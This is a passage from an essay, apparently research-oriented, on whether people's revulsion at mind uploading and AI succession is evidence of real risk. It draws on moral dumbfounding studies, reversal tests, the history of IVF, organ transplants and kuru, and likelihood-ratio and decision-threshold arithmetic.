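By the usual convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, while running a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist. The number of people needed in each of two groups is then approximately

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. For a small difference of 0.2, this gives about 393 people per group, and for a difference of 0.4 about 99.

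A total of 800 readers is enough for the sixteen stories, rather than 393 for each, because every comparison between details uses all 800. Only 50 people read each story, but 400 read that the uploads are conscious and 400 read that they feel nothing. Each of the other details also splits the readers into two groups of 400. The seventeenth story needs about 100 more readers, whom the researchers can compare with the 100 who read the two stories with all three reassurances, one with slime and one with light. These groups are large enough to detect a difference of 0.4.

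Testing whether consciousness has a larger effect with slime than with light requires comparing two differences, which takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single difference of the same size. The signal hypothesis is also tested three times, once for each risk, and a positive result on any test would count as support. If each test had a 5% error rate, at least one would come out positive by chance about 14% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the three tests keeps the overall error rate to about 5%, but raises the number of participants needed to detect a small effect from 393 to about 524 per group.

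The effect of the slime might also be smaller than 0.2. *Moral judgment as information processing* cites an analysis of more than 50 studies in which researchers made people feel disgust and then asked for moral judgements. The average effect was only *d* = 0.11, and it disappeared after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Detecting an effect of 0.11 would take about 1,300 people per group. But participants rate their revulsion at the sixteen stories, and disgusting imagery should affect revulsion more easily than moral judgement.

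A follow-up could vary the size of the risk by telling readers that scientists put the chance that the uploads feel nothing at 1%, 10% or 50%. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judge a large harm considerably more wrong than a small one, but that the amount matters much less when they judge impure acts. If revulsion at uploading works like a judgement of impurity, it may be about as strong at 1% as at 50%. In that case it could still be a useful sign that there is a risk, but its strength would not show how large the risk is.

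### Julie and Mark

Suppose people in the experiment recoil just as much when the uploads are conscious, nobody has died and every human value has survived. Concluding that the feeling has nothing to do with these risks could be a mistake. Psychologists drew a similar conclusion from a famous study, and the argument that followed shows how such reasoning can go wrong.

In a story used in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France, decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked roughly 30 American students whether this was acceptable, and only 20% said yes at first. The interviewer then answered the others' objections, pointing to the contraception if a student mentioned inbreeding and replying that there had been no emotional damage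 if a student mentioned that. By the end, only 32% accepted what the siblings had done. Many of the rest admitted that they had run out of reasons but said they just knew it was wrong.

The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgement, stubbornly and with some puzzlement, without reasons to support it. Jonathan Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the judgement and that people look for reasons afterwards. If so, the judgement remains when the harm is removed because the harm never caused it.

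Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked whether people believed the story. They had 24 students rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep it secret averaged 83. The claim that they would never do it again averaged 37, the claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them averaged 20.

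Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer told nearly all of the 21 that "no harm has occurred or will occur". None changed their verdict, and 15 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By the usual standard these students were dumbfounded. Yet when the interviewer finally asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not accept that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

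In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reasons for their disapproval. Of 53 students, 14 both accepted that the siblings came to no harm and agreed that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had disapproved of what the siblings did. After interviews about the inconsistency, only one still defended a judgement that his own beliefs did not support.

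### How common dumbfounding is

Other researchers think this estimate is too low. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) found dumbfounding in 20% and 16% of participants in two computer-based studies, with no interviewer present to pressure them. In a later paper, *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that agreeing with a reason is different from having acted on it. Suppose a man declines a swim because drying off is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded anyway, he says "Yeah exactly!" He endorses this reason, although it was not why he declined.

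Their largest study had 502 participants, of whom 88 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Excluding everyone who endorsed a reason, as Royzman's team had done, left only 9 of the 88. But that rule also excluded 66 of the 125 people who thought Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong. These 66 had endorsed a reason for condemning the act without condemning it, so the reasons people endorse are a poor guide to why they judge as they do.

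McHugh's team therefore set a stricter standard. To count as having a harm-based reason, participants had to mention harm without prompting, endorse it later, and apply it consistently to other risky activities, including boxing and rugby. By this standard, 69 of the 502 were dumbfounded. The standard seems too strict, because a person can sensibly accept boxers risking their own health but object to siblings putting their family at risk. The true figure in this study is probably between 9 and 69, or about 2% to 14%. Dumbfounding therefore seems real but uncommon, and much rarer than the original interviews suggested.

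McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, also found people who condemned an act but couldn't give a reason in Chinese and Indian samples and in one drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Rates ranged from 9% to 36%, depending on the story. In the Indian and Middle Eastern samples, the story that left the most people without a reason was about a man who pushes somebody off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. There is an obvious reason to object to this, because an innocent person dies. So someone who says they can't think of a reason may still be responding to a good one.

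### Risk without harm

Even a reader who believes that no harm occurred may have a reason to object. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) compares Julie and Mark to a drunk driver who gets home safely. People still blame the driver because he could have killed someone. The paper tests Railton's idea that the siblings likewise played Russian roulette with their relationship.

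They asked 238 Americans how likely it was that such acts could have had harmful consequences. In a version of the story about first cousins, people who saw more risk also condemned the act more, with a correlation of 0.64. In a second sample, perceived risk correlated at 0.66 with disgust, and disgust correlated at 0.80 with condemnation. These correlations don't show which came first, since people who already condemn an act may look for dangers in it. But in a further experiment, drawing some participants' attention to harms that could have occurred made their judgements harsher, so at least part of the condemnation depends on perceived risk.

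Like the drunk driver, Henry Willington, the scientist in the Helsinki studies, could not have known beforehand that he would be safe. He woke up unharmed inside the computer, but a reader could believe every word of the story and still think he had been reckless. Researchers who want a story to remove a risk must therefore state that there was no danger from the start and that the people involved had good grounds for knowing this.

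### When a reassurance fails to reassure

If a reader still feels revulsion after being told that a scenario's risk has been removed, there are at least two possible explanations. The feeling may be insensitive to the risk, as Haidt thought. Or the reader may reasonably doubt that the risk is gone, in which case the feeling still follows their estimate of the risk, as a signal should.

Doubt is especially likely with uploading. A writer can decide how a fictional machine looks and behaves, but whether such a machine would feel anything depends on which theory of consciousness is true. False beliefs are hard to remove even when they concern simple facts. Royzman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read made-up evidence about whether risk-takers are better firefighters. Learning later that the evidence was invented made little difference to what they believed.

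The belief checks are there to catch such doubts, but simply dropping everyone who did not believe their story could exclude too many people. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* lost more than half of its participants to simpler checks, and many people who understood a story would still fail a check of belief. Dropping the doubters would also undo the benefit of random assignment, because the readers who accept that uploads are conscious may have liked technology to begin with, while those who accept that uploads feel nothing may have distrusted it.

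It is better to keep everyone and adjust for how far the story changed their minds. Suppose 30% of readers think the uploads are conscious after the troubling version and 70% after the reassuring one, and that average revulsion is 0.4 points lower in the second group. The estimated effect of coming to believe that the uploads are conscious is then

0.4 / (0.7 − 0.3) = 1 point.

The calculation also shows how disbelief can hide a real effect. If only four in ten readers change their minds, a true effect of *d* = 0.5 will look like *d* = 0.2, and a study large enough to detect an effect of 0.5 could easily miss one of 0.2.

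The calculation assumes that the story affects revulsion only by changing that one belief. This assumption is often false. For example, participants in a study by Pauketat and colleagues took a sentient AI to be more autonomous as well. Every reader should therefore answer all the belief checks, plus one on whether the uploads might turn against people. The researchers should also run small pilot studies to find wordings that change one belief at a time.

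Revulsion can also produce doubts. A reader who finds the story repellent may decide afterwards that the uploads aren't conscious. Royzman's team reduced this problem by asking for the moral judgement and the beliefs four weeks apart. Researchers could also give some doubters better evidence, for instance that the uploads' artificial neurons reproduce every function that scientists have linked to consciousness. People who doubt for good reasons should then doubt at least a little less, and their revulsion should ease too. People who are rationalising will probably replace the doubt with a new one and feel as much revulsion as before.

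### Reversing the starting point

Some revulsion may come from status quo bias, a preference for the way things are just because they are that way. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease something, such as human intelligence, they need to explain why the present amount is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

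The simple test does not work for uploading, because nearly everyone's brain has no artificial part to reduce. Bostrom and Ord's second test avoids this problem. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and that people undergo a treatment that raises their intelligence enough to compensate. Years later, the chemical disappears from the water. Should people now reverse the treatment to avoid becoming cleverer than before? Anyone who says no seems to have accepted that higher intelligence would be an improvement.

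For uploading, imagine a virus that slowly kills neurons worldwide. Doctors replace each dying neuron with an artificial one, and after thirty years every adult has an artificial brain and feels much the same as before. Then the virus dies out, and a new treatment can turn artificial brains back into living ones. A participant who objects to artificial brains today, but would refuse the treatment in that world, appears to favour whichever kind of brain people already have.

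Caution may be a better explanation. If replacing a brain could kill its owner in either direction, a cautious person would refuse both times. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and costs of a change can justify leaving things alone. To remove those risks and costs, researchers could ask which kind of brain the next generation should be born with, since no existing person would have to change. Participants who choose living brains in both worlds have a steady preference for biology. Those who choose whatever is normal in each world are showing status quo bias.

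### The reversed experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and he expected most of them to refuse to plug in. Many philosophers concluded that people care about reality and not just about how life feels. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario, telling students that they were already in such a machine by mistake and could leave.

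When participants were told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay plugged in. When told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% stayed, and when told they were really prisoners, 87% did. If people cared about reality as much as Nozick supposed, far more should have left for Monaco. Much of people's reluctance to plug in seems to come from not wanting to give up the life they have.

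An uploading version would tell participants that they have been uploads for twelve years without knowing it, and that technicians can move them into healthy bodies grown from their own cells. If most people who recoil from uploading choose to stay uploaded, status quo bias looks like a good explanation for their reaction.

But the reversal changes the risks as well as the starting point. A woman who imagines discovering that she is an upload is imagining that the upload has experiences, because she is having them. The danger of dying in a transfer now comes from leaving the computer, not from entering it. Her revulsion would therefore disappear in this story even if it were a perfect response to the risks, so we can't use a shift towards staying to tell whether it was a bias or a response to real risks.

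Dan Weijers later wrote a fairer version of the experience machine story. A stranger learns that he has been switched between reality and the machine, spending half his life in each, and must now choose one for good. Both lives are equally familiar to him, so neither is the status quo. A slim majority of Weijers's participants thought he should choose the machine, whereas most people refuse it in Nozick's version.

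Researchers could do the same with a woman who has spent alternate years in her body and as an upload, with her memories copied across each time. Both lives are equally familiar to her, but the risk remains because readers can still doubt that she feels anything as an upload. If they still recoil when she chooses to live as an upload, a preference for the status quo is not the reason.

### Correcting an error or dulling a warning

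Revulsion often fades with exposure. Paul Rozin questioned medical students before and after they had spent months dissecting a corpse. Afterwards they were much less disgusted by the thought of touching a cold dead body, but no less disgusted by the thought of touching one that was still warm, because they had got used only to the kind of body they had handled.

Caplan treats the prospect of getting used to something as a reason to discount repugnance at it. Roache and Clarke likewise take the increasing use of cosmetic surgery as a sign that many people are becoming comfortable with some enhancements. But people can get used to dangerous things as well as safe ones, as when workers stop noticing the smell of a solvent that is poisoning them.

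To tell the two apart, researchers must test people on stories about dangerous scenarios as well as safe ones. Participants could spend a month reading about the daily lives of uploads, while a control group reads about something else. Both groups then read new stories, some with all three reassurances and some with a serious risk. The table gives invented results for three cases.

| | Recoil from risky stories | Recoil from safe stories |
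|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 80% | 60% |
| Exposure corrected an error | 78% | 25% |
| Exposure dulled a warning | 50% | 30% |

In the second row, people have stopped recoiling from safe uploads but still recoil from risky ones, so their reactions have become more accurate. In the third row, they recoil less from both kinds, but they distinguish risky from safe no better than before and now miss half of the real dangers.

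The stories read during the month should differ too. If every upload in them is happy, readers may become calm because the author showed them only good outcomes. A better test would give one group both good and bad outcomes and let them see which was which. That would give them the feedback a trained intuition needs, but it would train them on an author's guesses about uploading rather than on uploading itself.

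In the experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues, science fiction fans approved of uploading more than other people did, but the upload succeeded in every version of the story. We therefore don't know whether the fans would object to an upload that went wrong. The easiest first test would be to ask them.

### People who feel no revulsion

People can also lack revulsion for reasons unrelated to safety. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Jan Kulveit, 2025) explains why ideas in favour of succession might spread whether or not they are true. Thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, especially for people who are building it and want to see themselves as good. An idea that presents humanity's replacement as noble or inevitable removes that pain. Several such ideas are already circulating, including that AI systems are our children and that evolution was always heading this way.

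Money and ambition could have the same effect as the wish for comfort. Selection could too, because people horrified by the idea of AI successors are less likely to take a job building them or accept an invitation to a symposium about them.

This kind of explanation does not refute anyone's argument. The premises of Shiller's case for artificial replacement are no less plausible if some readers find its conclusion soothing. Fear and flattery also help ideas spread, so it would be just as easy to explain why people like to hear that humans are irreplaceable. But someone who discounts revulsion because it might come from bias should discount calm for the same reason, until there is evidence about what the calm responds to.

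Researchers could get that evidence by giving the sixteen stories to employees of AI companies and to equally knowledgeable people with no career or money at stake. If the employees are calmer even about stories in which the uploads feel nothing and care about nothing, their calm does not come from confidence that the risks are absent. To separate the effects of the job from those of selection, the researchers could question students before some of them join AI companies and again two years later. Selection would explain the calm of employees who were calm from the beginning. If others become calmer only after they are hired, and can't point to anything they have learned about the risks, motivated thinking is the likelier cause.

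The same stories would also reveal differences among enthusiasts. Faggella wants successors because he expects them to carry consciousness further than humans can, so he should recoil at a story in which they feel nothing. The researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AIs might read that version as calmly as the others.

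## Using the record of past revulsions to set a weight

Nobody has yet run those experiments, but the record of past revulsions can partly take their place for anyone deciding how far to trust their own revulsion at uploading or succession. People once recoiled from vaccination and the dissection of corpses, and they have also recoiled from torture. If people have recoiled more often from harmful practices than from harmless ones, revulsion deserves some weight in a new case.

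### Fischer's rule

Fischer imagines a man called Steve to show why people should judge disgust separately in each domain. Steve finds gay sex disgusting and at first condemns it, but then discovers that neither he nor anyone in his community has a good argument against it. The same thing happens with open relationships and several other sexual practices. When he later hears about people who like to have sex dressed as animals, he is disgusted again, but his disgust has failed so often in this domain that it gives him no reason to condemn the practice.

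Steve also finds dog fighting and factory farming disgusting, and he easily finds good reasons to object to them. He then reads about slaughter on the best family farms, where the animals live well and suffer only briefly, and the slaughter disgusts him too, though he can't say what is wrong with it. Fischer thinks Steve may keep trusting his disgust for a while, because it has been right about animals before.

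By the same reasoning, Kass could have been justified in condemning cloning without an argument if his earlier revulsions had turned out to have good reasons behind them. Fischer adds that people who doubt Kass's ideals will also doubt that disgust has a good record with new technology.

The rule is sensible, but the weight it gives to revulsion at uploading depends on which domain uploading belongs to. If a scan-and-copy upload is a new medical technique, revulsion at it should be grouped with revulsion at vaccination. If it kills the patient, the revulsion should be grouped with the horror of killing, which has an excellent record. AI succession could similarly count as a new technology or a conquest. People who disagree about the risk will choose different domains, and each choice will seem to confirm what they already thought.

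Fischer also counts a revulsion as a failure when nobody can find an independent reason for it. This biases the record against the signal hypothesis, which is about dangers that people cannot yet explain. A revulsion prompted by such a danger would count as a failure until someone found the explanation. A better test is whether the practice later proved harmful.

### Four kinds of case

Each past practice belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether most people recoiled from it at first and whether it did serious harm.

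| | Seriously harmful | Not seriously harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Most people recoiled | Hit: eating dead relatives | False alarm: dissecting corpses, and in vitro fertilisation as people usually tell the story |
| Most people did not recoil | Miss: cigarettes | Correct silence: spectacles |

The hit rate is the share of harmful practices that people recoiled from, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless practices that they recoiled from. Calculating either rate requires both rows.

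People who argue about repugnance usually offer examples of only one kind. In his Econlib post, Caplan lists repugnances that people were right to give up, such as those at vaccination, caesarean sections, interracial marriage, colonoscopies and paying for parking. He concludes that repugnance is "habitually unreliable". But all his examples are false alarms, and a list of false alarms doesn't show how often they occur. If people had recoiled from 50 harmless practices and calmly accepted another 4,950, the false alarm rate would be only 1%. Kass's examples have the opposite fault, since nearly all of them are cases where revulsion was warranted.

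### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in a woman's uterus, is the most common example of a revulsion that people outgrew. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* gives the usual account, starting with a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". During the 1970s, the US government suspended federal funding for IVF research, and Congress considered outlawing it. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born in England on July 25, 1978, and within a month most Americans approved of the procedure.

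The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* calls this an attempt to rewrite history. It argues that the public was fascinated and approved from the start, and that commentators invented a turnaround to suggest people will also get used to cloning and "designer babies".

The original polls, reprinted in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), mostly support the second account. Gallup interviewed Americans on August 4–7, 1978, less than two weeks after the birth. It found that 93% had heard of the baby, 60% favoured the procedure and 27% opposed it. Asked to imagine being married and unable to have a child, 53% said they would use IVF themselves. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003), Gallup's retrospective on the poll, describes the public reaction as mostly favourable.

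Opinion may still have changed between 1969 and 1978, but the two polls can't show by how much. Someone can think a procedure is against God's will without feeling revulsion. Gallup's question also mentioned that IVF would allow a husband and wife to have a child, which the idea of a "test-tube baby" might not have brought to mind in 1969.

The press was more hostile than the public. The Independent recalls that tabloid journalists wrote about "Frankenbabies" and calls the public reaction "decidedly mixed". The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* argues that intense media attention and anti-abortion groups' objections gave a misleading picture of what most people thought. If the table records what most people felt, IVF may belong in the bottom row as a correct silence, and would be a false alarm only for a minority that included some prominent critics.

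Kass was one of those critics, although he was more moderate than his reputation suggests. Kass (1979) recalls concluding in 1972 that it would be foolish to acquire and use the new powers over reproduction. But in a paper for the Ethics Advisory Board, which was advising the government on whether to fund the research, he wrote that treating a couple like Louise Brown's parents was perfectly compatible with reverence for human life. He still doubted that going ahead was wise and opposed federal funding, but he rejected a legal ban because "not every folly can or should be legislated against".

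Kass also used people's feelings to work out how much respect an early embryo deserves. People do not mourn an early embryo as they would a child, yet they would recoil from eating embryos, even if "human caviar" turned out to be a delicacy. He inferred that an embryo is more than meat but probably deserves less respect than a fully developed human being. He treated both the presence of one feeling and the absence of another as evidence, which is more careful than simply acting on revulsion.

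Americans who were cautious about IVF in 1978 could often give a reason. In a Harris survey of 1,501 women that August, 52% approved of IVF and 24% disapproved, but 63% wanted to prohibit it until further tests had shown whether it caused birth defects. Scientists could check that risk, and millions of mostly healthy children have been born through IVF since then, which largely settles the question.

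In the Gallup poll, 75% of people who could explain the procedure favoured it, compared with 53% of those who could not. Knowledge may have reduced people's revulsion, but education is another possible explanation, since 74% of people who had been to college were in favour, compared with only 30% of those who had not gone beyond grade school. Knowledge can also increase revulsion. One reader of Caplan's post pointed out that people become more repelled by industrial slaughterhouses as they learn more about them.

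Whether IVF counts as harmless depends on one's values. According to Illinois Baptist, a Gallup poll in May 2024 found that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong. But clinics usually create more embryos than they implant, and Americans are much more evenly divided over destroying the rest, which 49% found acceptable and 43% found wrong, according to Baptist News Global. The Southern Baptist Convention condemned IVF that June partly because embryos are destroyed. If a frozen embryo has the moral status of a child, IVF has done enormous harm, and revulsion at it was a correct warning.

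Kass's long-term worry is just as hard to score. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Genetic Genie* reports his view that the road from IVF "leads all the way to the world of designer babies", and that moving procreation from the home to the laboratory would be profoundly dehumanising. Some companies now offer to rank embryos by their predicted traits, so part of his forecast has come true, but statistics about healthy births can't show whether the practice is dehumanising.

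### Organ transplantation

Surgeons in Cape Town performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967. A Gallup poll a few weeks later found that about 70% of Americans were willing to donate their organs after death. An account of disgust based on blood and corpses would have predicted widespread horror, since the operation involved opening two bodies and taking a heart that had recently been beating in someone else. A legal survey in the Ethics Advisory Board's volume reports that all fifty states had adopted the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets any adult of sound mind leave all or part of their body to medicine.

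Hospitals also found ways to respect people's feelings about the dead. In its consent form, one Boston hospital promised that anyone who donated their whole body would be buried with a religious service of their choice, unless the family wanted the remains.

In 1968, a surgeon in Sapporo, Japan, transplanted the heart of a young man who had drowned, and critics accused him of taking it before the donor was dead. Prosecutors dropped the case, but no surgeon in Japan transplanted another heart until 1999. The danger critics suspected was real, since a surgeon who needs a heart has a motive to declare a death too early. Other countries dealt with it by agreeing on tests for brain death and keeping transplant surgeons out of the decision. In the three decades when Japan had no heart transplants, Japanese patients who could have had one died or had to go abroad for it.

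How we judge transplants also depends on when we judge them. Surgeons around the world transplanted about a hundred hearts in 1968, and most of the patients died within months. Someone filling in the table in 1970 could reasonably have called the operation harmful. By the late 1980s, better anti-rejection drugs had made it a standard treatment.

Most people now accept organ donation, but many still recoil from buying and selling organs, which the United States has banned since 1984. Some see the ban as protecting poor people from exploitation, while others blame it for deaths on the waiting list. Transplantation as a whole may be a correct silence in the United States, but the sale of kidneys could be a hit or a false alarm. So the rates of hits and false alarms also depend on how finely someone divides practices.

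### A revulsion that proved sound

When Australian patrol officers and missionaries reached the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, they learned that families ate their dead relatives. The Fore did this out of love, thinking it better for the dead to be eaten by their family than by worms. The outsiders found the practice repellent, and by about 1960 they had largely ended it.

Many Fore were then dying of kuru, a brain disease that made people tremble and lose control of their movements, and usually killed them within about a year. In the late 1950s, it killed around 200 people a year, most of them women and children. Researchers first suspected a genetic cause. In the early 1960s, the anthropologists Robert Glasse and Shirley Lindenbaum gathered evidence that pointed to the funeral meals, at which women and children ate the brain. In 1966, scientists reported that they had passed the disease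 to chimpanzees by injecting them with brain tissue from victims. Nobody born after the custom ended is known to have caught kuru.

This is close to an ideal case for the signal hypothesis, because the outsiders could not have identified the disease that made the practice dangerous. Under Fischer's scoring, their revulsion might have counted as a failure in 1955 and a success in 1965.

But the case supports only a narrow conclusion. Disgust evolved to detect things like infected flesh, so its success here is little evidence that it is reliable about uploading or AI. The same outsiders also raised false alarms, as when missionaries condemned dances and styles of dress that hurt nobody. The Fore felt no such revulsion, so for them the custom counts as a miss. Anyone who uses the table must therefore decide whose feelings to count before looking at the results.

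### A grave harm that aroused little revulsion

Cigarettes killed roughly 100 million people in the twentieth century, by the World Health Organization's estimate. In 1954, four years after major studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer, Gallup found that 45% of American adults still smoked. King James I of England had called smoking "loathsome to the eye, hateful to the nose" and dangerous to the lungs as early as 1604, but for most of the twentieth century people smoked in offices, trains and hospitals.

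Many people now find smoking disgusting, a change Fischer illustrates with research by Rozin and colleagues. The disgust became common only after evidence of harm was widespread, so it could not have served as a warning. Smoking was familiar and pleasant, and it killed people decades later, so little about it set off revulsion at the time. A gradual handover of decisions to AI systems would share these features.

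### Why the table is hard to fill

Historical examples probably overstate how often revulsion is mistaken. People remember the revulsions that they or their grandparents abandoned, because there was usually an argument and one side won. A justified revulsion tends to leave no record of such an argument. For example, nobody campaigns for restaurants to serve "human caviar", so there is no written history of the public rightly rejecting it. The most effective revulsions stop a practice before anyone tries it, so nobody finds out whether it would have been harmful.

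The bottom row also has gaps. People seldom record their indifference to harmless innovations, such as a new kind of door handle, and there have been far more of these than famous controversies. Leaving them out makes the false alarm rate look too high. Misses also go unrecorded when a harm was so slow that nobody traced it to its cause, and leaving those out makes the hit rate look too high.

Later acceptance of a practice also doesn't show that it is harmless. Roache and Clarke quote the conservative writer Yuval Levin's warning that "repugnance fades with habit". The 82% who accept IVF today therefore show that revulsion at it has faded or was never widespread, but not that the revulsion was mistaken.

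With so few well-documented cases, a dispute over one of them can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a historian finds four harmful practices, three of which aroused revulsion, and five harmless ones, two of which did. The hit rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is 40%. Suppose also that one of the two false alarms is IVF. A colleague who agrees with the historian about every historical fact but regards embryos as children would count IVF as harmful, which changes the rates to 80% and 25%. The historian would conclude that harmful practices arouse revulsion a little less than twice as often as harmless ones, while the colleague would conclude that they do so more than three times as often.

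For these reasons, nobody can calculate a reliable hit rate or false alarm rate for revulsion at new technology. But it is still useful to work out what different rates would imply.

### From rates to a probability

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. To update a belief, convert the original chance of serious harm into odds and multiply by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × (hit rate / false alarm rate).

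Suppose that, before we consider anyone's feelings, a new practice has a 10% chance of being seriously harmful, or odds of 1 to 9. If revulsion has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, the likelihood ratio is 2. Revulsion at the practice then raises the odds to 2 to 9, which is a chance of 2/11, or about 18%.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new practices are harmful, and that people recoil from 80 of the harmful ones and 360 of the 900 harmless ones. Then 80 of the 440 practices that arouse revulsion are harmful, which is again about 18%. Even with these fairly good rates, more than four in five revulsions are false alarms, mostly because harmless practices are so much more common.

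If people recoil from 60% of harmful practices and 55% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.09, and revulsion raises the chance that a practice is harmful from 10% to only 10.8%. The feeling would be almost worthless as evidence, even though people would recoil from most harmful practices. Anyone defending the wisdom of repugnance therefore has to show that harmless practices arouse it much less often than harmful ones, which a list of justified revulsions can't do.

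A lack of revulsion can also be evidence. If people feel revulsion at 80% of harmful practices and 40% of harmless ones, they feel none at 20% of the harmful practices and 60% of the harmless ones. A lack of revulsion therefore divides the odds of harm by three, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 3.6%. But these rates would not apply to gradual changes, since people may feel nothing while a slow loss is under way.

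### When the feeling should change a decision

A higher chance of harm matters to a decision only if it crosses the point at which holding back becomes the better choice. Let *C* be the cost of needless restraint, which people pay if they refuse a practice that would have been harmless. Let *M* be the cost of missed harm, which they pay if they go ahead and the practice turns out to be harmful. The calculation is the same as for the animal deciding whether to eat meat that might be bad. If the chance of harm is *h*, holding back is better when

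*h* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

The table applies this rule to the example in which revulsion raises the chance of harm from 10% to 18%.

| Cost of missed harm | Hold back if the chance exceeds | Before considering the feeling (10%) | After revulsion (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times *C* | About 5% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 6 times *C* | About 14% | Go ahead | Hold back |
| 3 times *C* | 25% | Go ahead | Go ahead |

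In this example, revulsion changes the decision only if *M* is between 4.5 and 9 times *C*. If missed harm is 6 times as bad as needless restraint, caution is warranted only once revulsion is taken into account, while at 20 times as bad it is warranted anyway. With the weaker rates of 60% and 55%, the range shrinks to between 8.25 and 9 times *C*, so revulsion would hardly ever matter.

Defenders of caution sometimes reply that a feeling can be worth obeying even if it is usually wrong. The best version of this argument is the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse's smoke detector principle. A good smoke detector goes off when someone burns toast, because one that didn't might also miss the start of a fire. Bodily defences such as fear, vomiting and disgust at meat that may be spoiled work in the same way, so a person's disgust may be working well even if it is often mistaken.

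The principle explains why false alarms are common, but it doesn't make each alarm more informative. Suppose making a detector more sensitive raises its hit rate from 80% to 98% and its false alarm rate from 40% to 80%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 2 to about 1.2, so an alarm now raises a 10% chance of fire only to 12%, although silence lowers it to about 1%. High stakes are a reason to act on a small chance of fire, but they don't make that chance larger. The decision rule already includes the stakes through *M*, so treating the alarm as stronger evidence because a fire would be terrible counts them twice.

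The losses from obeying a sensitive alarm are also small only in the setting that shaped it. An animal that refuses safe meat misses a meal. *Test Tube Baby Louise Brown Turns 35* (James, 2013) reported that people had conceived more than five million babies through IVF. If governments everywhere had obeyed the critics' revulsion and permanently banned the procedure, those children would not have been born, and many of their parents would have remained childless.

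People differ just as widely in how much they lose by refusing an upload. In the examples used for Agar's wager, a healthy person with little to gain should refuse unless her chance of surviving the procedure is at least 83%, while the dying woman should refuse only if hers is below about 2%. The same revulsion could reasonably change the healthy person's decision but almost never the dying woman's.

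People lose much less under some forms of restraint than under others. In 1978, Kass recommended withholding federal money from IVF but not banning it. Most of the women in the Harris survey wanted more testing first, and only 5% said IVF should never be available. A pause of a few years does deprive people of something, but usually far less than a permanent ban would.

Pausing AI succession would still allow a handover later, while a mistaken handover might be permanent. *M* could then be far more than 20 times *C*, and a small chance of disaster would justify waiting whether or not anyone felt revulsion. But the same formula would justify stopping almost anything if someone could imagine a large enough catastrophe, so people also need a reason to think the catastrophe is at all likely. Pausing would also do harm, such as deaths from diseases that better AI might have cured.

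### Millions of people may share one source

The revulsion of millions is stronger evidence of harm than one person's only to the extent that their reactions are independent. Ten independent reactions, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds of harm by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise a 10% chance to more than 99%. But if all ten people got their reaction from the same film, their agreement is evidence only of what the film was like, and the ten reactions should change the odds no more than one would.

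Statisticians have a formula for cases between these extremes. If *n* people's errors are correlated, with a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million people are worth about ten. Adding another million would make almost no difference.

People's reactions to new practices can't be close to independent, because a single opinion poll would then settle every dispute. If each person recoiled from 80% of harmful practices and 40% of harmless ones, independently of everyone else, a poll would find about 80% of people recoiling from any harmful practice and about 40% from any harmless one. A sample of 1,500 could easily tell these apart. The 1978 Gallup poll's margin of error, about two percentage points, describes how accurately it measured Americans' opinions of IVF, not how likely those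 opinions were to be right.

Revulsion also spreads from person to person. Caplan remarks that a class of children watching someone eat a chocolate-covered insect will shout "Eeew!" together, although each would probably be less judgemental alone. Fischer quotes the legal scholar William Miller, who thinks disgust helps hold communities together partly because people readily feel it on one another's behalf. Many people's reactions to AI successors could come from the same few famous films, the same religious tradition, or a wariness of strangers that all humans inherited. Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who grew up with different stories and formed their reactions before hearing anyone else's, though even these people share an evolutionary history.

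The same discount applies to calm about succession. If a hundred guests at a symposium have read the same essays and work for the same few companies, their calm counts as fewer than a hundred separate pieces of evidence that succession is safe.

### Counting each risk once

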